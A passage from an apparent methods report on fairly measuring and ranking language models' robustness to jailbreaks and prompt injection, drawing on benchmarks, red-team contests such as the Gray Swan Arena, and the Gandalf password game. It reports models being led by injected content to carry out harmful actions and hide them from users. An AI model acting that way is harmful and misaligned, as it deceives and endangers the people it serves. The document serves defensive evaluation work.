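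This calculation assumes that the 500 attacks are independent, but often they are not. For example, the evaluator may have written 50 goals and transformed each in ten ways. If the differences between E and F on prompts from the same goal have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the 500 prompts give about as much information as 179 independent ones. The paired interval then runs from −0.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero, so the result is no longer clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. An evaluator can run the same check by sending the set of attacks to one system twice.

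Rankings of many systems also need a correction for the number of pairs compared, because some pairs will appear to differ by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published comparison of nine models on a test of general knowledge. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a single statistical model that handles any number of systems, as well as groups of related questions. Neither paper concerns attacks, but the statistics are the same.

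### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, applies a shared attack set to models from several developers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report results for eight models with public weights. They picked the models by number of downloads, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Three models have no more than 31 billion parameters, and the other five are in the benchmark's "Large" class.

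To find their goals, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Two reviewers then selected 24 prompts for each of 11 hazard categories, or 264 in all, from the candidates that the most systems had handled safely. Maple and colleagues sent each of these *seed prompts* to every system, first unaltered and then altered by known jailbreak methods. Each attack was a single text message with no follow-up. They implemented 12 methods but left one out of the results because their judge could not assess it properly. They don't disclose which methods they used, so that developers can't train against them.

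The judge found unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the attacks. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the *Resilience Gap*. The gap varied greatly between hazards.

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Under attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
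| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The gap also varied between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain prompts. Success rates also varied by type of attack. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, while several other categories succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

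The baseline is the weakest part of these figures. With 24 seeds and eight systems, each hazard has 192 plain responses, so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three responses. For a single system with an average baseline rate, 264 seeds give that rate a margin of error of nearly 4 points, before any gain in precision from pairing. GPT-OSS 120B's gap of 3.3 points is therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The baseline also doesn't measure how often systems respond unsafely to ordinary harmful requests, because every seed had already drawn unsafe responses from at least two systems.

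The judge is also a serious problem. When checked against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but the measured rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge's error rates must therefore have been quite different on the benchmark, so the published ones can't be used to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise, and they withhold each system's results by hazard until they can attach proper margins of error. They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, but accept that its errors may vary between systems.

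### Why a change score cannot rank systems

The Resilience Gap is a *change score*, and change scores can favour the less safe system. Suppose that attacks raise System G's unsafe-response rate from 10% to 30% and System H's from 40% to 50%. G's gap is 20 points and H's is 10, so H looks more resilient. Yet G is safer both with plain requests and under attack, and an attacker who can choose between the two forms of a request would do no better against G than against H.

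Part of the problem is that H has fewer safe responses for attacks to turn unsafe. A system that complied with every plain request would have a gap of zero or less. Dividing each gap by the share of plain requests the system answers safely does not fix this example. Attacks turn at least 20 of every 90 of G's safe responses unsafe (22%) and at least 10 of every 60 of H's (17%), so H still appears more robust on those minimum figures. The benchmark's measured results for different hazards show the same pattern. Violent crimes had the largest gap but a lower unsafe-response rate under attack than hate, whose gap was less than a third as large.

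A change score measures only how much the attack methods add to what plain requests already achieve. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether safety training covers disguised requests, but less useful to a buyer, who should see both the rate for plain requests and the rate under attack. Maple and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their grades for jailbreak resistance on the rate under attack, which they compare with that of a fixed reference system.

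Negative gaps also need careful interpretation because they can have several causes. A system may produce fewer unsafe responses under attack because it detects the attack, because it can't interpret the altered request, or because the judge can't interpret the response. Maple and colleagues can't yet say which explanation applies to their three cases. Even detecting attacks may have a drawback, since a system trained to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak may refuse harmless requests written in a similar style.

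### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

A system that blocks everything scores well on a test set that contains only attacks. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test covering 335 categories of risk, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores because their providers' moderation filters stopped all 2,680 prompts before they reached the models. The test contained no matched harmless requests, so a buyer can't learn from it how often the same filters would stop a legitimate question.

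A filter of this kind usually contains a *detector*, a program that scores each request and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless requests that trigger an alarm. Suppose Detector P catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and Detector Q catches 88% with a rate of 1%. P may look better only because of where its threshold is set. To check, the evaluator can raise P's threshold until it also flags 1% of harmless requests. If P then catches 80% of attacks, Q is the better detector at that rate. The false-alarm rate matters in practice because most traffic is harmless. Out of 990,000 harmless requests, P at its original threshold would flag 49,500 and Q would flag 9,900.

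To give both detectors a 1% false-alarm rate, the evaluator runs them on the same harmless requests, say 10,000 that resemble those in real use, and sets each detector's threshold so that only its 100 highest-scoring requests raise an alarm. They then apply those thresholds to the shared attacks and compare the share that each detector catches. They also use a second batch of harmless requests to check whether the false-alarm rates are equal. The first batch has to be large because with 300 requests, the threshold would depend on just three alarms, and the true rate could easily be half or double the intended one.

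Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe such a protocol in *GATE AI*. Both work at Constellation Network, which makes Gate, the detector being tested, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Across 16 public datasets, Gate caught 98.9% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, and 95.4% when they held the rate to 1.0%. Changing the threshold alone therefore raised the share of missed attacks about fourfold, from 1.1% to 4.6%.

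To compare Gate with a competitor, Goehausen and Sousa adjust Gate's threshold so that its false-alarm rate on a dataset matches the competitor's published rate. The principle is sound, but the way they apply it favours Gate. They choose the threshold on the same examples that they use for scoring, which, as they acknowledge, slightly inflates Gate's results. They also train Gate on other examples from the same datasets, an advantage that the competitor may not have had. For most competitors, they show the matched result only where matching improves Gate's score.

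Goehausen and Sousa's comparison of Gate with Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, covers seven datasets, but the two detectors' false-alarm rates match on only two of them. On those two, Gate's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was higher by 6.4 and 3.0 points. Gate's largest lead, 30.2 points, was on a dataset for which nobody had published Lakera's false-alarm rate, so they assumed it was 1%. An independent tester who ran both detectors on fresh requests would avoid these problems.

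### Attacks chosen because they defeated one system

A test that sends the same attacks to every system can still be unfair if the attacks were selected because they worked on one of those systems. Suppose Systems E and F are equally robust to a large pool of attacks, with 20% succeeding on each, and an evaluator keeps only the attacks that succeeded on E. E's attack success rate on the resulting set is 100%, provided its responses don't vary. F's is 20% if the two systems have unrelated weaknesses, and higher if their weaknesses are similar.

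Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calls such distortions *ranking artifacts*, meaning predictable patterns in a ranking that don't come from the models' ability. The early evidence comes from tests of language understanding. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four such tests and 18 models. They used each model in turn as an "adversary", which meant that a filtering program removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representations. They then evaluated all 18 models on the hard questions that remained.

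Stronger adversaries left harder questions for everyone. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. (The weakest models had no room to fall.)

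Phang and colleagues point out a less worrying explanation for the unstable order, which is that chance can reorder the models when questions are so hard that they all score close to random guessing. But chance would move models up as often as down, so it doesn't explain why models consistently fell on sets filtered with themselves. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. Similarly, an evaluator who keeps only the few attacks scored as successful may be collecting ones that the judge scored wrongly.

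Later evidence on language-model attack sets is more limited but more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues looked for bias in their jailbreak sets and found no significant evidence of it. Their design probably helped, because they favoured prompts that worked on several of four models from three families, and they left those four out of the models they tested. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had models from four families write reasoning problems and found almost no advantage or disadvantage for models from the writer's family. This is weaker evidence about attack sets, since writing a problem is different from selecting one because a particular model failed it.

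The way a test's questions are selected can also favor some systems. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused, which could make those families look safer. It checks for this by comparing 15 models from the five families with three from other families, but a comparison with only three outside models could easily miss a modest bias.

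In the MLCommons benchmark, one of the eight tested systems, Qwen2.5-7B, had also helped to build the attacks. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude every such model, but discovered after the test that one attack method had used this one. They kept both the method and the model, and calculated how much removing the method's attacks could change the results. If the method supplied one eleventh of the attacks and all of them succeeded, removing them would lower a measured attack success rate $R$ by at most $(1-R)/10$. For a rate of 30%, that is 7 points, and Maple and colleagues report that the change would not affect the model's grade.

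This limit applies only to that method. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of three models the evaluators used to choose the best-performing settings for all the attacks. The other two, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, have newer relatives in the test. Two of those relatives, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had negative gaps, so any family penalty was evidently too small to dominate their results.

A shared set can favour some systems even without selection. For each goal, HarmBench supplies an opening phrase that some attack methods try to make the model produce, and nearly all of these phrases begin the same way. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured how likely different models were to use such an opening in reply to a harmless request. The models differed considerably, and for several safety-trained versions the opening was extremely unlikely. A method that aims for that phrase is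 therefore harder to carry out on some models than on others, because the models differ in style as well as safety.

An evaluator can reduce these biases by building attacks on models outside the comparison, or by building an equal number on each compared system. If the evaluator records where each attack came from, they can also drop the attacks built on one system, recalculate the ranking, and see whether that system rises. These steps do not show how each system would fare against attackers who adapt to it, which is the subject of "Giving every system the same attackers and the same effort".

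### What happens when an attack set ages

A fair set of attacks eventually becomes unfair, because developers train against known attacks and published prompts end up in the text from which new models learn. Goehausen and Sousa think that widely used prompt injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a large pretrained model. A new system can then recognise an old attack without being better at resisting a new one, which gives it an advantage over a system trained before the set came out.

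Secrecy slows this down, but it has to cover the whole test. Although Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private, their seeds, the plain prompts that the attacks alter, came from a public set. If a developer had trained its system on the seeds, the system would refuse them more often, while the altered prompts would still be new to it. The baseline would then fall, and the Resilience Gap would overstate the effect of the attacks. Maple and colleagues plan to use hidden seeds in future versions.

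The other remedy is to replace the attacks. *AIR-BENCH Live* rewrote every prompt in a 2024 test, added new risk categories, and ran the English prompts from both versions on 14 models with the same judge. Its safety score runs from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Place among 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4th, then 9th |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 8th, then 12th |
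| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 11th, then 7th |

The average score fell by 0.06, but the change for individual models ranged from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.03. Kimi K2 may have learned from the old prompts, or the new ones may suit it less well. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the added categories account for an unknown part of the difference.

Refreshing a set therefore breaks comparison across years unless somebody runs the same systems on both versions. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported an average drop in safety of 19.81 percentage points for 39 text systems under version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark. Under version 1.0, the average drop was 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues caution that the smaller drop is not evidence of safer models, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller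 models in the new test had a drop of about 21 points, close to the old average.

Suppose a developer's old system had an attack success rate of 20% on last year's set, and its successor has a rate of 15% on this year's. The developer can run the old system on the new set to find out whether the successor is better. If the old system's rate is 25% on the new set, the successor has improved by 10 points, but if it is 12%, the successor is worse. The developer can't just subtract the average change in difficulty instead, because the models in *AIR-BENCH Live* did not all shift by the same amount. The developer therefore needs to keep the old system in working order, including its filters and settings. If that is impossible, a group of hidden attacks included in both years' sets can link them, as long as neither system has trained on those attacks.

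## Giving every system the same attackers and the same effort

Sending identical prompts to two systems is fair only if attackers would use the same prompts on both. An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to the system's defences, so one person who attacks two systems will soon send them different prompts. If an evaluator keeps the prompts identical, a system may do well just because nobody has tried to get round its defences.

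When attackers adapt, each system should face people or programs with the same skill, the same knowledge of the system, the same incentive and the same budget of tries, time or money. The prompts may then differ between systems. Differences caused by attackers responding to a defence are part of that defence's effect, so removing them would lose some of what the test is meant to measure.

When one model's weights are public and the other's are secret, an evaluator has to decide what giving attackers equal knowledge means. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who can inspect everything inside a model, those who see its final text and the probabilities behind it, and those who see only the text. Giving attackers only text access to both models shows which one resists better on equal terms. If they can also use the public weights, the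 test shows which model is safer to deploy as it stands.

### Static and adaptive attacks on the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences against prompt injection on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the success rate was 21.7% for the most successful static attack on each defence and 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found rates near zero.

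Part of the 20-point rise on Qwen3-4B comes from testing the adaptive attacks on easier cases and counting one more of them. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 test cases but the adaptive ones, which take far more resources to run, on only 40, chosen because a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model in each. They also took the highest of six adaptive rates but of only five static ones, and a maximum over more attacks tends to be higher.

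The figures for individual defences are more useful for comparison because every defence faced the same 420 static cases and the same 40 adaptive ones. Each figure is an average over the attacks, not the maximum.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Sandwiching (reminders placed around outside material) | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard (a classifier that screens outside material) | 3.3% | 33.8% |
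| MetaSecAlign (a model trained to ignore injected instructions) | 3.5% | 12.5% |

On the static attacks, PIGuard looks about five times as good as Sandwiching. On the adaptive attacks, it let through twice as many as Sandwiching and did no better than having no defence. Each defence faced six attacks on 40 cases, or 240 results, and about 81 attacks succeeded against PIGuard and 39 against Sandwiching. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for each case appearing six times. The choice of cases can't explain it either, because both defences were tested on the same ones. The success rates against Sandwiching and the undefended model hardly changed between static and adaptive attacks, which suggests that the adaptive attacks were not simply stronger against every system. They gained most against defences that had learned to recognise particular attacks.

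He and colleagues ran the same six attack programs against every defence and let each program develop its own attacks, which is close to the ideal of an equal attacker. Nasr and colleagues instead picked the method they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, and mostly kept the tests that its designers had used. They warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, and say they wanted to find out whether a defence breaks, not how hard it is to break. Attacks strong enough to break every defence are a good check on claims of security, but they can't rank the defences. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompting defences, Sandwiching and Spotlighting. He and colleagues, using a different model, found average success rates of 16.3% for Sandwiching and 28.3% for Spotlighting.

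### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Programs can repeat the same effort on every system, but people's effort is harder to equalise, as the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena show. Dziemian and colleagues, who describe this Gray Swan contest, counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models after removing duplicates. Of these, 67,634 were sent for judging, and the judges accepted 8,648 as successes.

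The overall success rate is therefore 8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2% per attempt, or 8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8% per submission. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit, so the second figure leaves out most of the attempts that had obviously failed. It also depends on how willing people were to submit doubtful cases, which could vary from model to model. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts for their published range of 0.5% to 8.5%. The rate per attempt is better for comparing models, although it counts any unsubmitted successes as failures.

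The same ambiguity affects the earlier Gray Swan contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it defines the rate over user sessions. (The contest's rates for direct and indirect attacks, quoted earlier, are defined the same way.) The contest's 3.4% per attempt is close to the Arena's 3.2%, whereas comparing 12.7% with 3.2% would make it seem that models had become four times as robust within a year. Even the per-attempt rates are not directly comparable, because the models, scenarios and success criteria differ.

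In most of the Arena's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model both carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Requiring both widens the gap between the most and least robust models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, while Claude Opus 4.5 carried it out in about 2% and hid it in a quarter of those. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times Claude's when both are required, and about eight times Claude's for the action alone. The combined ratio is more relevant to a buyer whose staff read only the final answer, and the ratio for the action alone is more relevant to a buyer who worries about the action itself.

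Every attacker saw the same scenarios, knew the exact action that would count as harmful, and competed for the same $40,000 in prizes. The models' anonymised names appeared in alphabetical order with the first as the default choice, so the default was effectively random. The organisers also asked providers to turn off their filters, so the ranking describes models without the protection that a customer might get. They switched off extended reasoning where they could, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. That setting could explain part of the small gap between Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

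Effort remained uneven, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts while Claude Opus 4.5 received only 12,000. Even when models are anonymous, people notice which ones are easier to break and may spend more time on them.

Dividing by attempts corrects for the number of attempts but not for who made them. With 130 to 160 attackers on most models, the average participant tried only about four of the 13 models, so the models did not all face the same people. Dziemian and colleagues also found groups of nearly identical successful attacks. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, one person had written every attack. The largest group worked on nine models. If its writer had skipped one of those nine, that model would have looked more robust without being any harder to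 attack.

The contest's design allows a better comparison than the overall rates. For any two models, an analyst could take the people who attacked both and compare each person's success rates on the two. A person's general skill then cancels out, although their effort on each model may still differ. The analyst should estimate uncertainty by resampling people rather than attempts, because attempts by one person resemble each other. The published 95% interval for attacks on tool-using agents, 4.68% to 4.96%, is so narrow because it treats tens of thousands of attempts as independent.

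### Rerunning the successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depended on which attackers had targeted which models. They turned the contest's output into a shared attack set by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models. The three models without image support received 2,449.

Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the least robust, with 45% succeeding, compared with 51% for Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Each model's total includes attacks first found on that model. Without those attacks, the difference would still be large, because Claude Opus 4.5's rate would fall below 2% and Gemini's would still be at least about 37%.

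The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on robust models also tended to work on weaker ones.

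Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, which most models share. A simpler possible explanation is that attacks differ only in strength, so those strong enough to beat the hardest target also beat easier ones. The scenarios may matter too, because people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the two main waves, and those 13 may be the easiest for any model. With just 44 attacks, each transfer rate also has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

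The contest and the rerun together give good grounds for saying that Claude Opus 4.5 was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro under this threat model. Different attackers can't explain a gap that persists when both models receive the same attacks. The bottom of the ranking is much less certain, because Gemini was last by a wide margin in the contest but not in the rerun. The order of models with similar rates is also uncertain. The rerun is not fully independent evidence, since its attacks came from the contest. More than three-quarters of them came from models outside the Claude and GPT families, and attacks from weak models transfer poorly to strong ones, so this mix makes the strong models look particularly good.

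### Assigning attackers at random

An evaluator who can decide which attacker meets which system can use a much stronger method, random assignment. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack either System J or System K, and a computer assigns each person to one of them at random, with equal probability. Skilled people are then as likely to get J as K, and so are people who are determined, malicious or merely curious. The evaluator does not need to measure any of these traits, or even know that they matter.

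To put this formally, let $Y_i(J)$ equal 1 if attacker $i$ would succeed against J and 0 otherwise, and define $Y_i(K)$ in the same way. Nobody can observe both for a fresh attacker. With random assignment, though, the people sent to each system are a random sample of all the attackers, so

$$E[Y_i \mid \text{sent to } J] - E[Y_i \mid \text{sent to } K] = E[Y_i(J) - Y_i(K)].$$

The left side is the expected difference between two success rates the evaluator can measure. The right side is the average effect of facing J instead of K for this population of attackers.

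Random assignment balances skill on average, but any single draw can be uneven. If 100 of the 1,000 attackers are skilled and each system gets 500 people, J will usually get between 41 and 59 of the skilled ones. An ordinary confidence interval allows for that variation. Small tests are riskier because if only four of 40 attackers are skilled, all four will end up on the same system about one time in nine. Since a few people produce most of the successes in contests like the Arena, an evaluator with few attackers should first measure everyone's skill on a practice system, then pair people of similar skill and randomly assign one from each pair to each system.

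The sample size is the number of attackers, not prompts, because the study randomly assigns attackers to systems. If 40 people write a million prompts, the study still has only 40 random assignments.

### The Gandalf experiment

Pfister and colleagues used a public game called Gandalf, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The software assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings: a general chatbot, a program that summarises text, or a chatbot limited to one topic.

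Players worked through a series of levels with different defences, and had to find the password at each level before moving to the next. Level A had no defence, and level B had a short instruction to protect the password. Next came three C levels, in random order for each player. One used a word filter, one used a second model as a checker, and one used a longer instruction. Level D combined these defences.

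The simplest result to interpret is the average number of levels that players solved, because it includes people from the start of the game.

| Setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Summariser | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| One-topic chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Players made the least progress against GPT-4o-mini in all three settings, and they got further with the general chatbot than with either narrower one. Randomisation supports attributing both patterns to the systems, at least for these players and this game.

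The results for single levels are harder to use. Pfister and colleagues report an *attacker failure rate*, the share of attackers who stop without succeeding. For the one-topic chatbot, the rates for two of the models were as follows.

| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A (no defence) | 13% | 17% |
| B (short instruction) | 34% | 73% |
| C1 (word filter) | 48% | 41% |

GPT-4o-mini seems to be the weaker model at level C1, but the players who reached C1 against it were probably better attackers. Only 27% of those who tried level B against GPT-4o-mini got through, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5. Multiplying the success rates at the three levels gives a rough estimate of how many players would pass all three if nobody left in between: 0.87 × 0.66 × 0.52 = 30% for GPT-3.5, and 0.83 × 0.27 × 0.59 = 13% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is therefore the stronger model when everyone who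 started is counted, which is the comparison that the random assignment supports. Pfister and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that one can assess the C levels only by how much security they add to level B.

The random order of the C levels makes those three defences easier to compare, but it does not remove all selection. A player who meets the word filter second or third has already beaten another defence and learned from it. The cleanest comparison would use only the first C level that each player met.

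A change in the odds of assignment during the trial could also affect the results. Pfister and colleagues made the change on 23 October, when they looked for gaps in their data. GPT-3.5's share of new players fell from 60% to 25%, while GPT-4's rose from 10% to 37.5%. If equal numbers of people played before and after the change, 71% of GPT-3.5's players came from the earlier period, but only 21% of GPT-4's did. Any difference between early and late players would distort a comparison that pooled the two periods. The systems themselves also changed in at least one way, because until 21 October an error had put a second, wrong password into one of the general chatbot's levels. The remedy is to compare the models within each period and then combine the two results.

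### Dropout, learning and volunteers

Random assignment makes the groups of attackers comparable at the start, but they can become unequal as people drop out. Gandalf's players could stop whenever they liked, so a high failure rate may mean that a defence resisted many good attacks, or that players got bored and left. Dropout is a legitimate part of the result if the evaluator wants to know how many casual attackers would succeed. If the concern is persistent attackers, dropout distorts the result, and paying people to spend a fixed amount of time on their assigned system would reduce it. In either case, the evaluator should still count the people who leave.

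Having each attacker try several systems means the same people test each one, but what they learn on one system can affect their results on the next. Randomising the order may not make the comparison fair, as the Arena's transfer results show. Suppose fresh attackers succeed against System J 5% of the time and against System K 20% of the time. What they learn on J, the more robust system, raises their success rate against K to 30%, but what they learn on K doesn't help them against J. If half of the attackers start with each system, the average rates are 5% and 25%, and the gap is 20 points instead of 15. Using only each attacker's first system gives the right answer but discards half the data.

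Attackers can also gain experience over the course of a contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because o3 joined late, when participants may already have learned from attacking the other models. Similarly, GPT-5.1 joined the Arena only for the second main wave. Entering every system on the same day avoids this problem.

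Even a perfect experiment measures robustness only against the kind of people who took part. Gandalf's players were volunteers trying to extract a made-up password, and each level gave them a hint about its defence. Criminals may be more patient, better equipped or less skilled. If J withstands both beginners and experts better than K does, it will probably also withstand other attackers better. If J is better only against beginners, the answer depends on how many experts attack in real use, as discussed in "Adjusting for a different mix of attacks".

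A developer can test with real attackers instead of volunteers by randomly assigning each new account to one of two versions of a system. The developer does not need to know which accounts belong to attackers, because both versions should get about the same number of them. The developer only needs to compare the number of successful attacks per 100,000 accounts assigned to each version, provided that the judge detects successes equally well on both. Attackers who open several accounts can see both versions and apply what they learn on one to the other, so the method works best over short periods.

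### Measuring the effort to a first success

Instead of fixing the effort and counting successes, an evaluator can measure how much effort a success takes. This helps when nearly every system eventually breaks. After the 2025 contest, its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most were close to 100%. The differences that were plain at one query had therefore largely disappeared by the tenth. (Ten queries is not what a newcomer would need, since all of these attacks had already worked on some model.)

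The unit used to measure effort can change how systems rank. Suppose System J takes 20 seconds to respond and System K takes two. In an hour, an attacker can make up to 180 tries on J and 1,800 on K, so K could resist each try better and still be broken sooner. Tries are the natural unit for comparing models, but hours or money are better for comparing whole systems, where slow responses and account limits also hinder attackers.

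Many studies measure effort only for attackers who succeeded, which can make a strong system look weak. Pfister and colleagues define *attacks per exploit* as the average number of attacks that a successful attacker needed. For GPT-4o-mini as a summariser, it was 9.8 at level B and 46.6 at the C level with the longer instruction, but only 2.0 at level D, which combines all the defences. The average was low because the few attackers who succeeded at level D did so quickly, and it excluded the 83% who failed. For GPT-4o-mini as a general chatbot, nobody passed level D, so the measure is undefined there.

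He and colleagues report a similar figure for the new defence they propose. Successful adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B took a median of 19 rounds against it, compared with 11 against MetaSecAlign. However, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of 240 runs against the new defence and 12.5% of 240 against MetaSecAlign, so the medians come from about seven and 30 successes. What counts as a round also differs between attack programs. The success rates are stronger evidence that the new defence is better, although its designers ran the test.

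*Survival analysis*, which medical statisticians developed to study times until death or relapse, deals with this problem. If an attacker stops after 40 hours without success, the time to success is unknown but is more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* and keep it in the calculation. In this invented example, ten attackers spend up to 40 hours each on either system.

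| | System J | System K |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who succeed | 8 | 2 |
| Average time of those who succeed | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| Total time of all ten | 240 hours | 332 hours |
| Total time per success | 30 hours | 166 hours |

The second row makes K look easier to break, but the last row shows that each success against K took more than five times as much effort. Dividing total time by the number of successes properly estimates the average time to a first success if the hourly chance of success stays the same.

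The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* does without that assumption. It gives the share of attackers who have still not succeeded by time $t$:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $t_j$ runs over the times at which somebody succeeded, $d_j$ is the number who succeeded at that time, and $n_j$ is the number still trying just before it. Say that five people attack a system for up to ten hours. One succeeds after three hours, one gives up after five, one succeeds after eight, and two are still trying at the end. The estimate is 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53, so about 47% of such attackers would succeed within ten hours. Counting the person who gave up as a failure would give 40%, and leaving that person out would give 50%.

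The method assumes that people who give up early would have been as likely to succeed as those who carry on. That is doubtful in a game like Gandalf, where people are likely to leave because they are making no progress. If they do, the estimate will understate the system's robustness. Stopping everyone at the same limit does not introduce this bias.

If nobody breaks a system within the budget, the test can't measure its time to first success, but it can still estimate an upper limit on the share of similar attackers who would succeed. If ten independent experts each spend 40 hours on a system and all fail, then with 95% confidence no more than 26% of similar experts would succeed in that time. If only two experts try and fail, the limit is 78%. A developer could truthfully call the system unbroken in either case, so a buyer should ask how many people tried, how skilled they were and how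 long they had.

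## Adjusting for a different mix of attacks

After the attacks have happened, an evaluator can no longer assign attackers to systems or fix a list of prompts. But if someone recorded the kind of each attack, the evaluator can still estimate how often attacks would have succeeded against each system if both had faced the same mix. Medical statisticians call this *standardisation* and have long used it to compare death rates between populations that differ in age or health.

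### Direct standardisation

In *direct standardisation*, the evaluator picks one reference mix of attacks and applies it to every system. Let $w^*_k$ be the share of kind $k$ in the reference mix and $p_{s,k}$, as before, the success rate of that kind against system $s$. The standardised rate is

$$R^*_s = \sum_k w^*_k\, p_{s,k}.$$

In the example of Systems A and B, crude attacks succeed 2% of the time on A and 1% on B, and skilled attacks succeed 40% of the time on A and 30% on B. Of the 20,000 attacks on the two systems together, 55% were crude and 45% skilled. Under that pooled mix, A's rate is 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 19.1%, and B's is 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 14.05%. The raw rates were 5.8% for A and 24.2% for B, so the adjustment reverses the order, and B's rate is now 5.05 percentage points lower than A's.

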